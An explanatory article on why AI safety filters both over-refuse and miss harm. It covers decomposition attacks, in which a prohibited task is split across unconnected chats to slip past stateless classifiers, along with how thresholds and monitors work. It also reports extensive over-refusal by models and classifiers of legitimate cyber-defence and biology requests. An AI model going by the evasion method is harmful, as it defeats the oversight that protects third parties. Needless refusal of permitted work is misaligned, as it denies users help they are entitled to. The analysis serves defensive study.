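# Splitting a refused request into narrower questions: why safety filters fail in both directions

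## What does it mean for a safety filter to judge a combination?

A safety filter is the part of an AI service that decides whether to block a user's request before the model answers, or the answer before the user sees it. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, run these filters because their usage policies prohibit certain kinds of help, such as help with weapons, computer break-ins or fraud.

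Many tasks consist of several questions, and the answers together can provide something that no single answer contains. A filter can misjudge such a combination in two ways. It may refuse a legitimate task even though it would have allowed each part separately, or it may allow a series of harmless-looking questions whose combined answers provide what the policy prohibits.

Decomposition means dividing a task into narrower questions and assembling the answers afterwards. It is called a decomposition attack when someone does it to get a result that the service would refuse if asked directly. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that these attacks are hard to detect because ordinary users ask for the same pieces, so a filter that looks at one piece cannot tell an attack step from normal use. Innocent users also have reason to narrow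 their requests. OpenAI's help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* advises people whose permitted request was blocked to try again with a narrower scope. Because narrowing a request is similar to splitting it, an attacker's first question and an honest user's second attempt can look the same to the filter.

### Classifiers and model refusals

Two mechanisms can turn down a request. The first is a model refusal, in which the answering model has been trained to decline the request and writes the refusal that the user reads. The second is a safety classifier, a separate automated system that checks the request or the answer and either blocks it or lets it through. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the classifiers around Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, as smaller AI systems that detect harmful outputs and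 requests for restricted biology work. OpenAI also uses both mechanisms. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection of misuse as safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model.

It can be hard to tell from the outside which mechanism acted. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide for programmers, that decisions by either one are labelled "refusal", with an extra field for the subject area, such as cybersecurity or biology, when a classifier made the decision. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, that field can also be empty. A block does not always end in a refusal, because under fallback the service passes the blocked request to a less capable model, which usually answers it.

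This distinction affects how to read test results. For instance, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how safely the model handles difficult conversations, but OpenAI ran those benchmark tests without the system-level safeguards, so the scores measure only the model's own behaviour. The finished product also includes classifiers, which may block a request that the model alone would have answered.

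Classifiers also differ in what they read. An input classifier reads the request before the model answers, so it can only go by what the request suggests about the answer. An output classifier reads the answer, often while the model is still writing, which is why a service sometimes cuts an answer off halfway. If it reads only the answer, it can miss the meaning of a reply such as "yes, the second one", which depends on the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore use an exchange classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic. The classifier checks the prompt first, then checks the growing answer a few word-pieces at a time, always together with the prompt. It therefore already judges a small combination, a question and its answer.

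### Scores, thresholds and the two errors

A classifier assigns each text x a score s(x). A higher score means a higher estimated probability that x contains prohibited material. The service chooses a threshold t and blocks x whenever s(x) ≥ t.

Whoever deploys the classifier has to choose the value of t. Cunningham and colleagues based their choice on how much blocking they would accept. In one experiment, they set the thresholds so that the classifiers would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, and then measured what determined attackers could still extract. A score above the threshold doesn't have to lead straight to a refusal. In their two-stage design, a classifier that uses little compute screens all the traffic and passes roughly a tenth of it to a more accurate classifier, and only the second can block.

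Wherever the threshold lies, the filter can make two errors: an over-refusal (false positive), where it blocks a request that the service's own policy permits, and a missed harm (false negative), where it releases content that the policy prohibits. Both definitions take the policy as given, so a block that correctly applies a policy someone considers far too strict is not an over-refusal. A delay also doesn't prove that the user did anything wrong. According to OpenAI's help page, a notice of an additional check does not by itself mean the company has found a violation.

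For a given classifier, lowering the threshold t catches more prohibited requests but also blocks more permitted ones, and raising it does the reverse. Some over-refusal is therefore deliberate. Anthropic says its cybersecurity safeguards for Fable 5 deliberately block a range of requests, most of them benign, as a "safety margin". It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Reducing both kinds of error requires a classifier that better separates prohibited requests from permitted ones. Anthropic says it retrained its biology classifier in the summer of 2026 to draw finer distinctions between benign and risky questions.

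### The unit of judgement

So far x has stood for "a text", but the amount of text matters a great deal. The unit of judgement is the stretch of activity that a filter looks at when it decides. The smallest practical unit is a single message. An exchange classifier looks at a message and its answer together. Cunningham and colleagues train one type of classifier on data in which one label covers a whole exchange, and their method allows for openings that are harmless until later text changes their meaning.

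A filter that judges a whole conversation judges more than the two sides' messages. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that the checks cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, attached files and web search results, so words the user never typed can cause a block. If the user switches back to Fable 5 after a block and the original message is still in the conversation, the classifier may fire again, whatever the new question is.

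Some risks become apparent only across several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes cases in which a request looks ordinary unless it is read with faint signs of harmful intent from an earlier chat. OpenAI responded with safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier warning signs. The system keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In May 2026 the summaries covered self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI said it might explore biology and cybersecurity later. By September the company reported that Astra's safeguards handled context across conversations better, and that its monitoring systems took in more of that context for users it assessed as high-risk.

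The largest unit a filter can judge is all of a service's traffic. Sun and colleagues describe one research design that groups similar transcripts from different accounts and passes suspicious groups on for closer inspection. Another design, TwinGate, compares each request with earlier requests from any user, without using account data.

A stateless filter judges the current request alone, while a stateful monitor also considers earlier requests, whether from the same conversation, the same account or anywhere. Sun and colleagues write that most language model services rely on stateless defences. The two companies' own accounts suggest that the largest services have moved partly beyond such defences, at least for certain subjects and users. A monitor with a wide view still has to determine which requests belong together. It may miss a prohibited request made in pieces if it splits one person's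 questions across several histories, or detect a harmful project that nobody is pursuing if it merges the questions of unrelated people.

### An office administrator's exercise

The rest of this discussion uses phishing training as a harmless example. Phishing messages are fraudulent messages that trick people into handing over passwords or opening harmful files. Many employers train their staff against phishing by sending them simulated phishing emails. According to the US standards agency NIST (2023), the people who run these programmes look at how many employees fell for the message (the click rate) and how many raised the alarm (the report rate).

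Suppose that an office administrator, with her management's approval, prepares such an exercise and wants an AI model's help with three things:

- q₁: a list of warning signs that staff should learn to notice;
- q₂: a realistic notice to send out as the test;
- q₃: a record of who clicked.

Each of the three is unremarkable alone, since security leaflets list warning signs, offices send notices every week, and newsletter software counts clicks. But a fraudster trying to deceive the same employees could use all three.

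Requests of this kind are dual-use, meaning that they are useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes, however alarming they sound. Anthropic's standard example is scanning code for security holes, which defenders do to repair them and attackers do to break in. The company sorts cybersecurity requests for Fable 5 into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Security awareness training is classed as benign, and phishing that delivers malware is prohibited. Fraud and social engineering (manipulating people rather than machines) fall outside the cybersecurity classifier if they involve no malware, though other classifiers cover some of the topics outside it. The administrator's exercise belongs in the benign group, but it contains a piece of writing that looks like it belongs in another group when read out of context.

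Hardly anything in the text, then, separates the administrator from the fraudster. Anthropic makes the same point about high-risk dual-use work, where the legitimate case depends on "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The administrator can write that her management approved the exercise, but the fraudster can write the same thing.

### The failures in notation

Let S = {q₁, …, qₙ} be a set of questions. Let F(x) = 1 if the filter blocks x, and F(x) = 0 if it passes x. Let P(S) = 1 if the service's policy prohibits the combined answers to S, and P(S) = 0 if the policy permits them. Assume throughout that the filter passes each question by itself, so F(qᵢ) = 0 for every i. Three cases matter.

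1. F(S) = 1 and P(S) = 0. The filter blocks the whole although the policy permits it. This is an over-refusal of the combination.
2. P(S) = 1, but the questions arrive separately and the filter never weighs S as a whole. Every answer goes out, and the person who collects them holds the prohibited result. This is a missed harm.
3. F(S) = 1 and P(S) = 1. The filter blocks the whole, and it is right to.

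The third case is easy to forget, particularly for someone who has just received a refusal. In terms of scores, cases 1 and 3 are identical: every s(qᵢ) lies below t, and s(S) lies at or above it. Only P(S) differs. That the service would answer each part separately is therefore no proof that it was wrong to refuse the whole. (How a whole can score higher than any of its parts, and how permitted answers pile up into a prohibited one, are questions with some machinery behind them, and each gets its own treatment later.)

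In the second case, the danger depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the answers than without them. Scattered facts that anyone could look up do not become dangerous because a chatbot supplied them. Sun and colleagues build a version of this condition into their experiments. They include a task only if the protected service refuses it outright, the attacker's own weaker model cannot complete it unaided, and it splits into at least two requests that each pass the filter alone.

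Two simple filters could screen the phishing exercise in different ways. The first scores each of the three questions separately, even when they all arrive in one message. The second scores only the combined request, with a threshold strict enough to block one that asks for both a deceptive notice and a record of clicks.

| Who asks, and how | Filter that judges only parts | Filter that judges only the whole |
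|---|---|---|
| Administrator, all three questions in one request | Passes: correct | Blocks: over-refusal |
| Fraudster, all three questions in one request | Passes: missed harm | Blocks: correct |
| Fraudster, one question in each of three unconnected chats | Passes: missed harm | Has no whole to judge, so passes: missed harm |

A filter that judges only the parts answers all of the administrator's questions, but it also answers all of the fraudster's. A filter that judges only the whole stops the fraudster only if he asks for everything at once, and it refuses the administrator for the same reason. A looser threshold would let both through.

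No threshold setting can get both of the first two rows right. Suppose the administrator and the fraudster send the same words, S. Whether the policy prohibits the result also depends on the context c, meaning who is asking and with what authority. The policy is therefore a function P(S, c), which equals 0 for the administrator and 1 for the fraudster. The filter reads only S, so it returns the same verdict for both and is wrong about one of them. Sun and colleagues similarly argue that, when a task is divided into pieces, better classification of the current request alone cannot resolve the ambiguity, because an honest user may send the identical request.

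## Why can a whole request be refused when each part would be answered?

Suppose the administrator sends all three questions in one message and is refused, then asks them one at a time and gets three answers. Several mechanisms can produce this result, and they look the same to her. Companies describe some in their help pages. The evidence for others comes from experiments on guard models, which are safety classifiers that developers publish for anyone to run. Commercial services mostly keep their classifiers and scores private, so applying the experimental results to them is an inference.

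### Evidence adds up

Imagine a classifier that counts sensitive elements. It starts from −4, adds 1.5 for each element it finds, and converts the total z into a probability p with the logistic function:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −4 + 1.5k and k is the number of elements.

The administrator's message contains three such elements: phishing, a deceptive notice, and a record of who fell for it. Suppose each of her questions, asked separately, contains only one.

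| Sensitive elements | z | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.0 | 2% |
| 1 | −2.5 | 8% |
| 2 | −1.0 | 27% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 62% |

With a threshold of 50%, only the whole message crosses it. No single question comes close.

The numbers are invented, but adding is a sensible way to combine clues. Each element here multiplies the odds that the request is prohibited by e^1.5, or about 4.5. Under Bayes' rule, this multiplication is correct when the clues are independent, meaning that among permitted requests (and likewise among prohibited ones) the presence of one element doesn't change the probability of the others. Phishing exercises break that condition because anyone who runs one needs all three elements. Once two are present, the third adds little evidence, so a classifier that still adds the full 1.5 is counting the same clue several times.

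At least one guard model adds up evidence by design. LLaDA-Guard, which Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Safety Reconstructed*, compares how probable a text is under the label "unsafe" with how probable it is under the label "safe":

s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

It estimates both terms by hiding word-pieces and summing the log-probabilities of the hidden ones, then applies the logistic function above to s. Every word-piece raises or lowers the total, so harmless wording can cancel alarming wording, which is impossible in the invented classifier.

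Most other guards just predict the word "safe" or "unsafe", and nobody can read the weights off them directly. The NotInject test gives some indirect evidence. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built it to study filters against prompt injection, which is text that smuggles instructions into a model. They looked for words that rank much higher in attack prompts than in ordinary ones, such as "ignore", and had a language model and then three people with security expertise filter the list. A language model then wrote 339 harmless sentences, 113 each with one, two and three trigger words. Lek and colleagues ran eight guards on these sentences, where any flag is a false alarm.

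| Guard | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.8% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| WildGuard | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Six of the eight filters flagged more sentences with three trigger words than with one. Granite Guardian's average confidence in its false alarms also rose from 61% to 71%, as one would expect if evidence accumulates. But the counts are tiny. Granite's figures are based on 2, 6 and 12 sentences, and Llama Guard 3's increase is a single sentence. The three groups also contain different sentences, so the comparison doesn't show whether the parts of a flagged sentence would pass on their own. LLaDA-Guard raised no false alarms, which shows that adding up evidence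 need not produce them if the harmless words also count.

### More text gives more chances of a false alarm

A filter can also check a long text piece by piece and block all of it if it flags any piece. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in twenty checks is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%.

Real segments are correlated because they come from one request about one subject. This makes false alarms rarer overall but concentrates them on the same people. If all twenty segments were copies of each other, the request's chance of a false alarm would stay at 1%. Suppose instead that 5% of requests concern a sensitive subject, and that each segment of those requests has an independent 20% chance of a false alarm, while all other requests have none. The average per segment is still 1%. Only about 5% of requests set off an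 alarm, compared with 18% if all segments were independent, but people who write about the sensitive subject are blocked about 99% of the time (1 − 0.8^20).

Some monitors do work this way. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a monitor that scores an answer at every position and takes the highest score as the risk of the whole answer, so the risk can rise as the answer grows but never fall. Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier also checks an answer repeatedly as the model writes it, but the checks are far from independent because each one rereads the earlier text.

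The effect of repeated checks depends on the error rate of a single check. The SingProbe report gives Llama Guard 3 an average false-alarm rate below 0.1% on five collections of ordinary material, such as maths problems and programming exercises. At 0.06% per check, twenty independent checks would raise at least one false alarm about 1% of the time. Repetition becomes a serious problem for requests close to the policy's boundary, where the rate per check is much higher.

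Repeated checking alone doesn't explain why the administrator got three answers. If a filter judges each segment by itself and blocks the whole because of the seventh, it will also block the seventh when it is sent alone, so she would get two answers and one refusal. Something else must differ between her two attempts. The model may word its answer differently the second time, or the classifier may read each segment together with the text before it.

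Guards are not automatically more likely to flag longer text, either. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short passages, some harmful and some harmless, in encyclopaedia text and tested fifteen guard configurations. As the total length grew from about 250 words to 32,000, the share of harmless passages that the guards correctly passed changed by only 1.3 percentage points on average. It rose for eleven configurations. The other four often produced output that did not fit the required format, which the researchers counted as false alarms. Detection of the harmful passages fell by about 50 percentage points, mainly because the filler diluted the evidence.

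This is good evidence that adding harmless text does not by itself raise a score, but it is weaker evidence about real documents. Before the test, Chen and colleagues ran each chunk of filler through a set of guards and discarded it if even one guard flagged it. This removed passages that might have caused a false alarm by chance. Their guards also classified each text as a whole. Among other remedies, they propose splitting long inputs into chunks, which makes a hidden harmful passage easier to detect. But if a service then blocked an input whenever any chunk was flagged, the chance of a false alarm would again rise with the number of chunks.

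### Filters learn surface cues from their training data

Developers train a filter on examples of what to block and what to allow. If certain words occur mostly in the examples to block, the filter can do well in training by reacting to those words and ignoring the rest of the sentence. Researchers call this shortcut learning. A request that combines several tasks tends to contain more of these words than any one of its parts.

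Kim and Kim (*Refuse without Refusal*, 2026) traced part of the problem to the way safety examples are worded. A typical training answer to a harmful request begins with a stock statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request"), followed by a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim kept the requests the same and varied the answers. They fine-tuned four models that had no earlier instruction training, using 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples each time. Then they counted how often the models answered harmful questions and harmless questions that only sound harmful, like "How do I blow up a balloon?"

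Here is the share of questions that one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, answered. The harmless questions come from the test collections XSTest and OKTest, and the harmful ones from AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct.

| What the safety examples contained | Harmless: XSTest | Harmless: OKTest | Harmful: AdvBench | Harmful: MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then rationale | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
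| Refusal statement only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Rationale that names the requested action | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

Removing the stock statement nearly doubled the share of harmless XSTest questions that the model answered. Rationales that named the requested action helped further, probably because they tied the refusal to what the person wanted to do. However, compliance with harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct also rose, from 2% to 6%. On four tests with adversarially worded requests, the rationale-only model complied with 20% of harmful requests on average, about the same as the 21% for the model trained on both parts.

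A fixed opening statement can make a model answer fewer harmless questions even when the statement isn't a refusal. When Kim and Kim opened every rationale with "Thank you for asking!", the model answered only 44% of the harmless XSTest questions. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from using one fixed opening that the model can attach to surface cues. With fifteen differently worded refusal statements, the model answered 55% of the questions, which was more than with a single refusal statement but fewer than with none.

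Another of their experiments tested the link between refusals and individual words. They picked five alarming keywords, including "shoot" and "money", and added the refusal statement only to training answers whose request contained one chosen keyword. With "shoot" as the keyword, the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing that word, down from 88%. When the keyword was a different one, the rate for "shoot" questions hardly changed from 88%. The evidence for "money" is weaker. Compliance on "money" questions fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the keyword, but it also fell to 42% when any of the other keywords was used. Only 6 points of the drop can therefore be attributed to the choice of "money" as the keyword, which is three of the fifty test questions.

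These experiments concern model refusals in fairly small models, so they do not directly explain blocks by a separate classifier. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, give a more general reason why refusals spread. Training a model to refuse a prompt x also changes its behaviour on another prompt x′, roughly in proportion to how similar the model's internal responses to the two are:

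change in P(refuse | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K measures how far a training step on x carries over to x′. Lu and colleagues found that K between toxic prompts and prompts that only looked toxic stayed high throughout safety training. When they trained two larger models to reject more than 90% of toxic prompts, the models also rejected more than 20% of the harmless lookalikes. Something similar could happen when a request combines several parts. If a request for a complete phishing exercise is closer to the fraud examples in training than a question about warning signs is, learning to refuse those examples will make the model more likely to refuse the exercise than the question. These studies didn't measure K for a whole request and its parts, so this is a guess.

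Better data can undo much of the effect. After training their guard, Li and Liu fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can hardly be an attack, so any token the guard flagged had to be a shortcut. They generated 1,000 harmless sentences around the flagged tokens and retrained the guard from scratch. Its accuracy on NotInject rose from 64% to 87%, and its detection of attacks rose from 76% to 77%. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) had a comparable result with political persuasion in *Safety for Whom?*. Training a model on refusals alone raised its refusal rate on harmless XSTest questions from 2% to 74%. They then added pairs of prompts on the same topic, one harmful and one harmless, and tested the model on new pairs. With the added pairs, the model refused 4% of the harmless prompts instead of 33%, and 88% of the harmful ones instead of 92%.

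Relying on surface cues can also make a model both refuse more harmless text and miss more attacks. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested models with extra training against prompt injection. The ordinary Llama-3-8B model refused none of 61 harmless pieces of technical documentation containing phrases like "override timeout settings". Two versions with different defence training refused 25% and 71% of them, and caught only 27% and 37% of real attacks, compared with 83% for the ordinary model. A defence that Meta trained on a newer Llama model refused almost no harmless text, so the damage depends on how the training is done.

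### The filter reads more than the question

The filter's classifier scores a question together with everything else in the model's context. The same question can therefore fail in an existing conversation and pass in a new chat, because the surrounding text may be different.

The checks on Claude Fable 5 cover memory, files, search results and content from connectors, which link Claude to outside services. If the administrator attaches last year's report, which quotes a real fraudulent email, and asks how many employees raised the alarm, the classifier reads the email as well as her harmless question. If it blocks the request and the report stays in the conversation, her next question may fail for the same reason. Anthropic notes that editing the earlier message before retrying often helps, which fits this explanation. Anthropic, which runs the classifier, documents the mechanism but gives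 no figures for how often material the user didn't type causes a block.

A guard model's label for an answer can depend heavily on the question beside it. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe answers with a safe question and then with an unsafe one, and had guard models classify only the answer. Qwen3Guard labelled the answers unsafe 42 percentage points more often when the question was unsafe, WildGuard 31 points and LLaDA-Guard 6 points. The results for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate templates for questions and answers, barely changed. A classifier needs the question to interpret the answer, but some classifiers then label a safe answer unsafe because of the question.

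Extra text can also lead a guard to allow a request it would otherwise block. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested guards on 6,795 harmful queries, with and without five harmless Wikipedia passages added to each, much as a search-assisted chatbot would add them. The passages changed the verdict on about 11% of the queries, and in 72% of those cases the guards let through a query they had caught without the passages. A single passage produced most of the effect. Attaching a document may therefore trigger or remove a refusal for reasons that have little to do with the user's question.

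### Length and complexity can look like concealment

People who try to trick a filter sometimes hide their request in code or complicated instructions. A classifier trained to catch them may also flag a harmless request because it contains code or complicated instructions.

Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, about a Claude model from 2025, warned that very long or complex system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model) "may resemble attempts to obfuscate behavior", particularly if they contain intricate conditional logic. Encoded text could also trigger the filters, as could git commit hashes, the strings of letters and digits that label saved versions of a program. Programmers often paste these hashes into chats. The page advised users who needed such content to explain in the surrounding text how and why they were using it. The version for developers,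 Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, suggested that developers consider whether they needed such content at all.

Combining tasks makes this kind of false alarm more likely. The administrator could ask for one notice in a sentence. If she wants three notices for different departments, with separate rules for part-time staff and a different follow-up depending on who clicked, she has to write conditional instructions, and her message starts to resemble the kind Anthropic warned about. Harmless filler hardly raised false alarms in Chen and colleagues' tests, so the conditions are probably a bigger problem than the length. The help pages give no rates, and Anthropic has since built new classifiers for newer models, so the warning may not apply to those models in the same way.

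### One verdict covers everything

A classifier usually has to return a single verdict on the whole message, even if only one of the three questions is borderline. A refusal then blocks the administrator's question about warning signs along with the notice. The single verdict alone cannot explain why a message is refused when every part would pass separately, but it does explain why a small change in one part's score, caused by the surrounding text, can leave all three questions unanswered.

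The effect is easy to see in *Safe Transformer* (Feng, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026), which builds a single safety bit into a small Llama model. The model helps when the bit is 1 and refuses when it is 0. It sets the bit once, from the prompt, and keeps that value for the entire answer. On XSTest, the model refused 99.5% of the unsafe prompts but helped with only about 32% of the safe ones.

Feng and colleagues also set the bit by hand. With the bit fixed at 1, the same model helped with 95% of the safe prompts, about the same as the original model. So the misjudged bit had caused nearly all of the over-refusal, and nothing later in the answer could correct it. But with the bit fixed at 1, the model also refused only 39% of the unsafe prompts, so leaving it there doesn't solve the problem. Services have other options, such as answering part of a request.

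### When refusing the whole is correct

A whole request can rightly score higher than its parts, because the policy's target is often itself a combination. Anthropic said that Sonnet 4.5's filters were meant to stop "extended, end-to-end" work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while allowing general scientific discussion. A filter built for that purpose should score a complete workflow higher than a textbook question on the same subject. If it scored them equally, it would have to block both or allow both.

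A request's purpose is often clear only when its parts are read together, and reading them together can justify answering a request as well as refusing it. Lu and colleagues give the example "How to kill a python process". "Kill" and "kill a python" sound alarming, but the last word shows that the request is about a computer program. A filter that judged only fragments would refuse it.

If the invented classifier's score of 62% for all three elements is calibrated, 62 of every 100 requests with that score are prohibited. Blocking all 100 is right more often than not, but it also turns away 38 legitimate users. The administrator may be one of them. If so, her complaint about the refusal is justified, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the classifier is broken.

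Real guards are not calibrated well enough for their scores to be read as actual probabilities. On a test set of only harmless prompts, Lek and colleagues measured an average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy of 24 percentage points for the largest Qwen3Guard and 15 for LLaDA-Guard. Calibration also depends on who uses the service. The example's starting value of −4, set before the classifier has seen any of the elements, reflects how rare prohibited requests are. They would be rarer still at a company that sells phishing training. With a starting value of −6 there, the administrator's message would score 18%, and the same classifier with the same threshold would allow it.

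## How often are legitimate requests refused, and does splitting them help?

The administrator's chance of being refused depends on her subject, her wording and the service she uses, so there is no general rate of over-refusal. Researchers have measured rates for particular groups of users, including one in a field close to hers.

### Requests from a cyber-defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI, analysed 2,390 single requests to AI models and the models' answers. The requests came from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request served a legitimate defence, and the models refused 291 of them, or 12.2%.

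Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2% and Meta's Llama 3.3 6.6%. All three models date from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to today's services. Refusal rates varied more by task than by model. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means configuring a computer to make it harder to break into. They refused 34.3% of requests about analysing malware, 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9% about responding to an incident. They refused none about analysing logs, which are records of a system's activity.

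The researchers used a program that searched each answer for stock phrases and counted any match as a refusal. The total is meant to include flat refusals, refusals with an explanation, and vague answers that avoid the details. (*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell's (2026) summary for Scale, describes the 12.2% as outright refusals only, which doesn't match the paper.) One of the stock phrases was "potentially malicious", so a model that helped a student examine a file and called the file potentially malicious would have been counted as refusing. This may have inflated the figure for malware analysis in particular.

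Three of the researchers also labelled 200 answers by hand. They found refusals in 35% of them, compared with the program's 50%, and agreed with the program on 80% of the answers. This implies that about a third of the answers the program labelled as refusals were not, and that about 5% of those it labelled as non-refusals were refusals. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their reported rates are upper bounds. But refusals made up a much larger share of the sample than of the full collection, where missed refusals would add more to the total. If the same error rates held throughout, the true rate would be 0.65 × 12.2% + 0.05 × 87.8%, or about 12.3%, so the overall rate may be roughly right even though many of the individual labels are wrong.

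### Attack words and claims of permission

Campbell and colleagues also compared requests by wording. They checked for eleven words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" and "payload", and for phrases suggesting the user had permission, such as "blue team" (the defending side in an exercise) or "authorized".

| What the request contained | Refused |
|---|---|
| No attack word | 11.2% |
| An attack word | 30.5% |
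| No sign of permission | 11.6% |
| A sign of permission | 21.8% |
| An attack word but no sign of permission | 28.7% |
| An attack word and a sign of permission | 50.0% |

The models refused 30.5% of requests with attack words and 11.2% of the others, a ratio of 2.72, but these words explain few of the refusals. Since the overall refusal rate was 12.2%, only about 5% of the requests, or about 120, contained an attack word. The models refused fewer than 40 of these, compared with about 250 requests that had none of the listed words.

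Judging by the arithmetic, Campbell and colleagues seem to have compared the requests containing attack words with all the remaining requests, whatever they were about. The two groups are therefore probably not semantically equivalent, although the paper describes them that way. Students who wrote "exploit" may have been asking about more sensitive tasks.

A further test suggests that refusals depend more on a request's meaning than on its vocabulary. The researchers trained one predictor of refusals on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and another on the attack words and signs of permission. Given one refused request and one answered request, the first predictor would correctly pick out the refused one about 83% of the time and the second 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the requests closest in meaning to a refused request, 33% were also refused, compared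 with 12% of those closest to an answered request. This fits the earlier finding that training a model to refuse one prompt makes it refuse similar ones.

The most surprising result is that students who mentioned that they were authorised were refused more often. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate such claims with attempts to trick them. To test this, they had a language model remove the signs of permission from requests while keeping the technical content. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, which closed most of the gap with requests that had never mentioned permission.

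This is better evidence than the raw comparison, but it is still not conclusive. The paper describes the reworded requests as ones that the models had refused. Models often answer differently on a second attempt, so some of the improvement could come from asking again, and the researchers don't report repeating the original wording. Their list of signs of permission also included "pentest" (short for penetration test, a simulated attack), so some of the "authorised" requests may have been for riskier work. The 50% in the last row of the table is based on only about ten requests that contained both an attack word and a sign of permission, judging from the percentages.

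Newer models may react differently to such claims. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists as a weakness that the model accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does.

### Harmless questions that sound dangerous

Most research on over-refusal uses invented questions. XSTest (2023) supplied the alarming-sounding but harmless questions in several of the experiments described earlier. OR-Bench (Cui and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea on a much larger scale, using prompts written by a language model.

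Further safety training can lower a model's XSTest score. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested six small open models in *UpSafe°C*, which scored between 86.4% and 96.8% on the harmless prompts. After ordinary fine-tuning on safety examples, all six scored lower, by 10.6 percentage points on average, with scores ranging from 68.0% to 90.8%. They also became safer on tests with harmful prompts. These are older models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about the systems most people use.

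These tests also usually leave out the separate classifiers, which can matter a lot. In the system card for Fable 5, Anthropic reports very low rates of over-refusal on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias, but people who asked the finished product about biology encountered much more over-refusal.

### A filter that blocked almost all of biology

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable Claude model. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic warned that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and said they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Elsewhere in its launch material, it called them "still stricter than would be ideal".

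An average refusal rate across all sessions doesn't show how often people with biology questions were refused. An anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gave the model 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions. It used the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects and told the model to reply with only the letter of the right answer. Claude Opus 4.8, the control, answered all 120.

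| Subject | Questions Fable 5 blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The total of 43 blocks, or 36%, depends on the choice of subjects, so it shouldn't be compared with the 5% of sessions. With 15 questions each on school biology and virology, a gap of four could easily be chance, so the test doesn't show that the filter was stricter on school biology. It does show that a question's subject alone could be enough to trigger a block, because the questions were short and required a single-letter answer, and those on philosophy or mathematics passed under the same conditions.

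Users described similar cases. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a journalist asked "What is protein?" and got a reply from the weaker model, although Fable 5 answered the same question soon afterwards. A press report, *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, quoted an immunologist who complained that the filter treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. It also listed programmers' complaints, including one that Fable 5 refused to help edit a security specialist's CV.

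Biologists have complained about OpenAI's filters as well as Anthropic's. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a discussion on OpenAI's user forum, a virologist reported being blocked after asking whether the acidity inside cells changes during a viral infection. Another researcher could not get a finished manuscript proofread. Such threads attract people with complaints, so we can't use them to estimate how common the problem is. But these posts include an example of how a false alarm can disrupt work. One researcher had left OpenAI's programming agent running overnight before a deadline, and it stopped partway.

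### Why Anthropic accepted the false alarms

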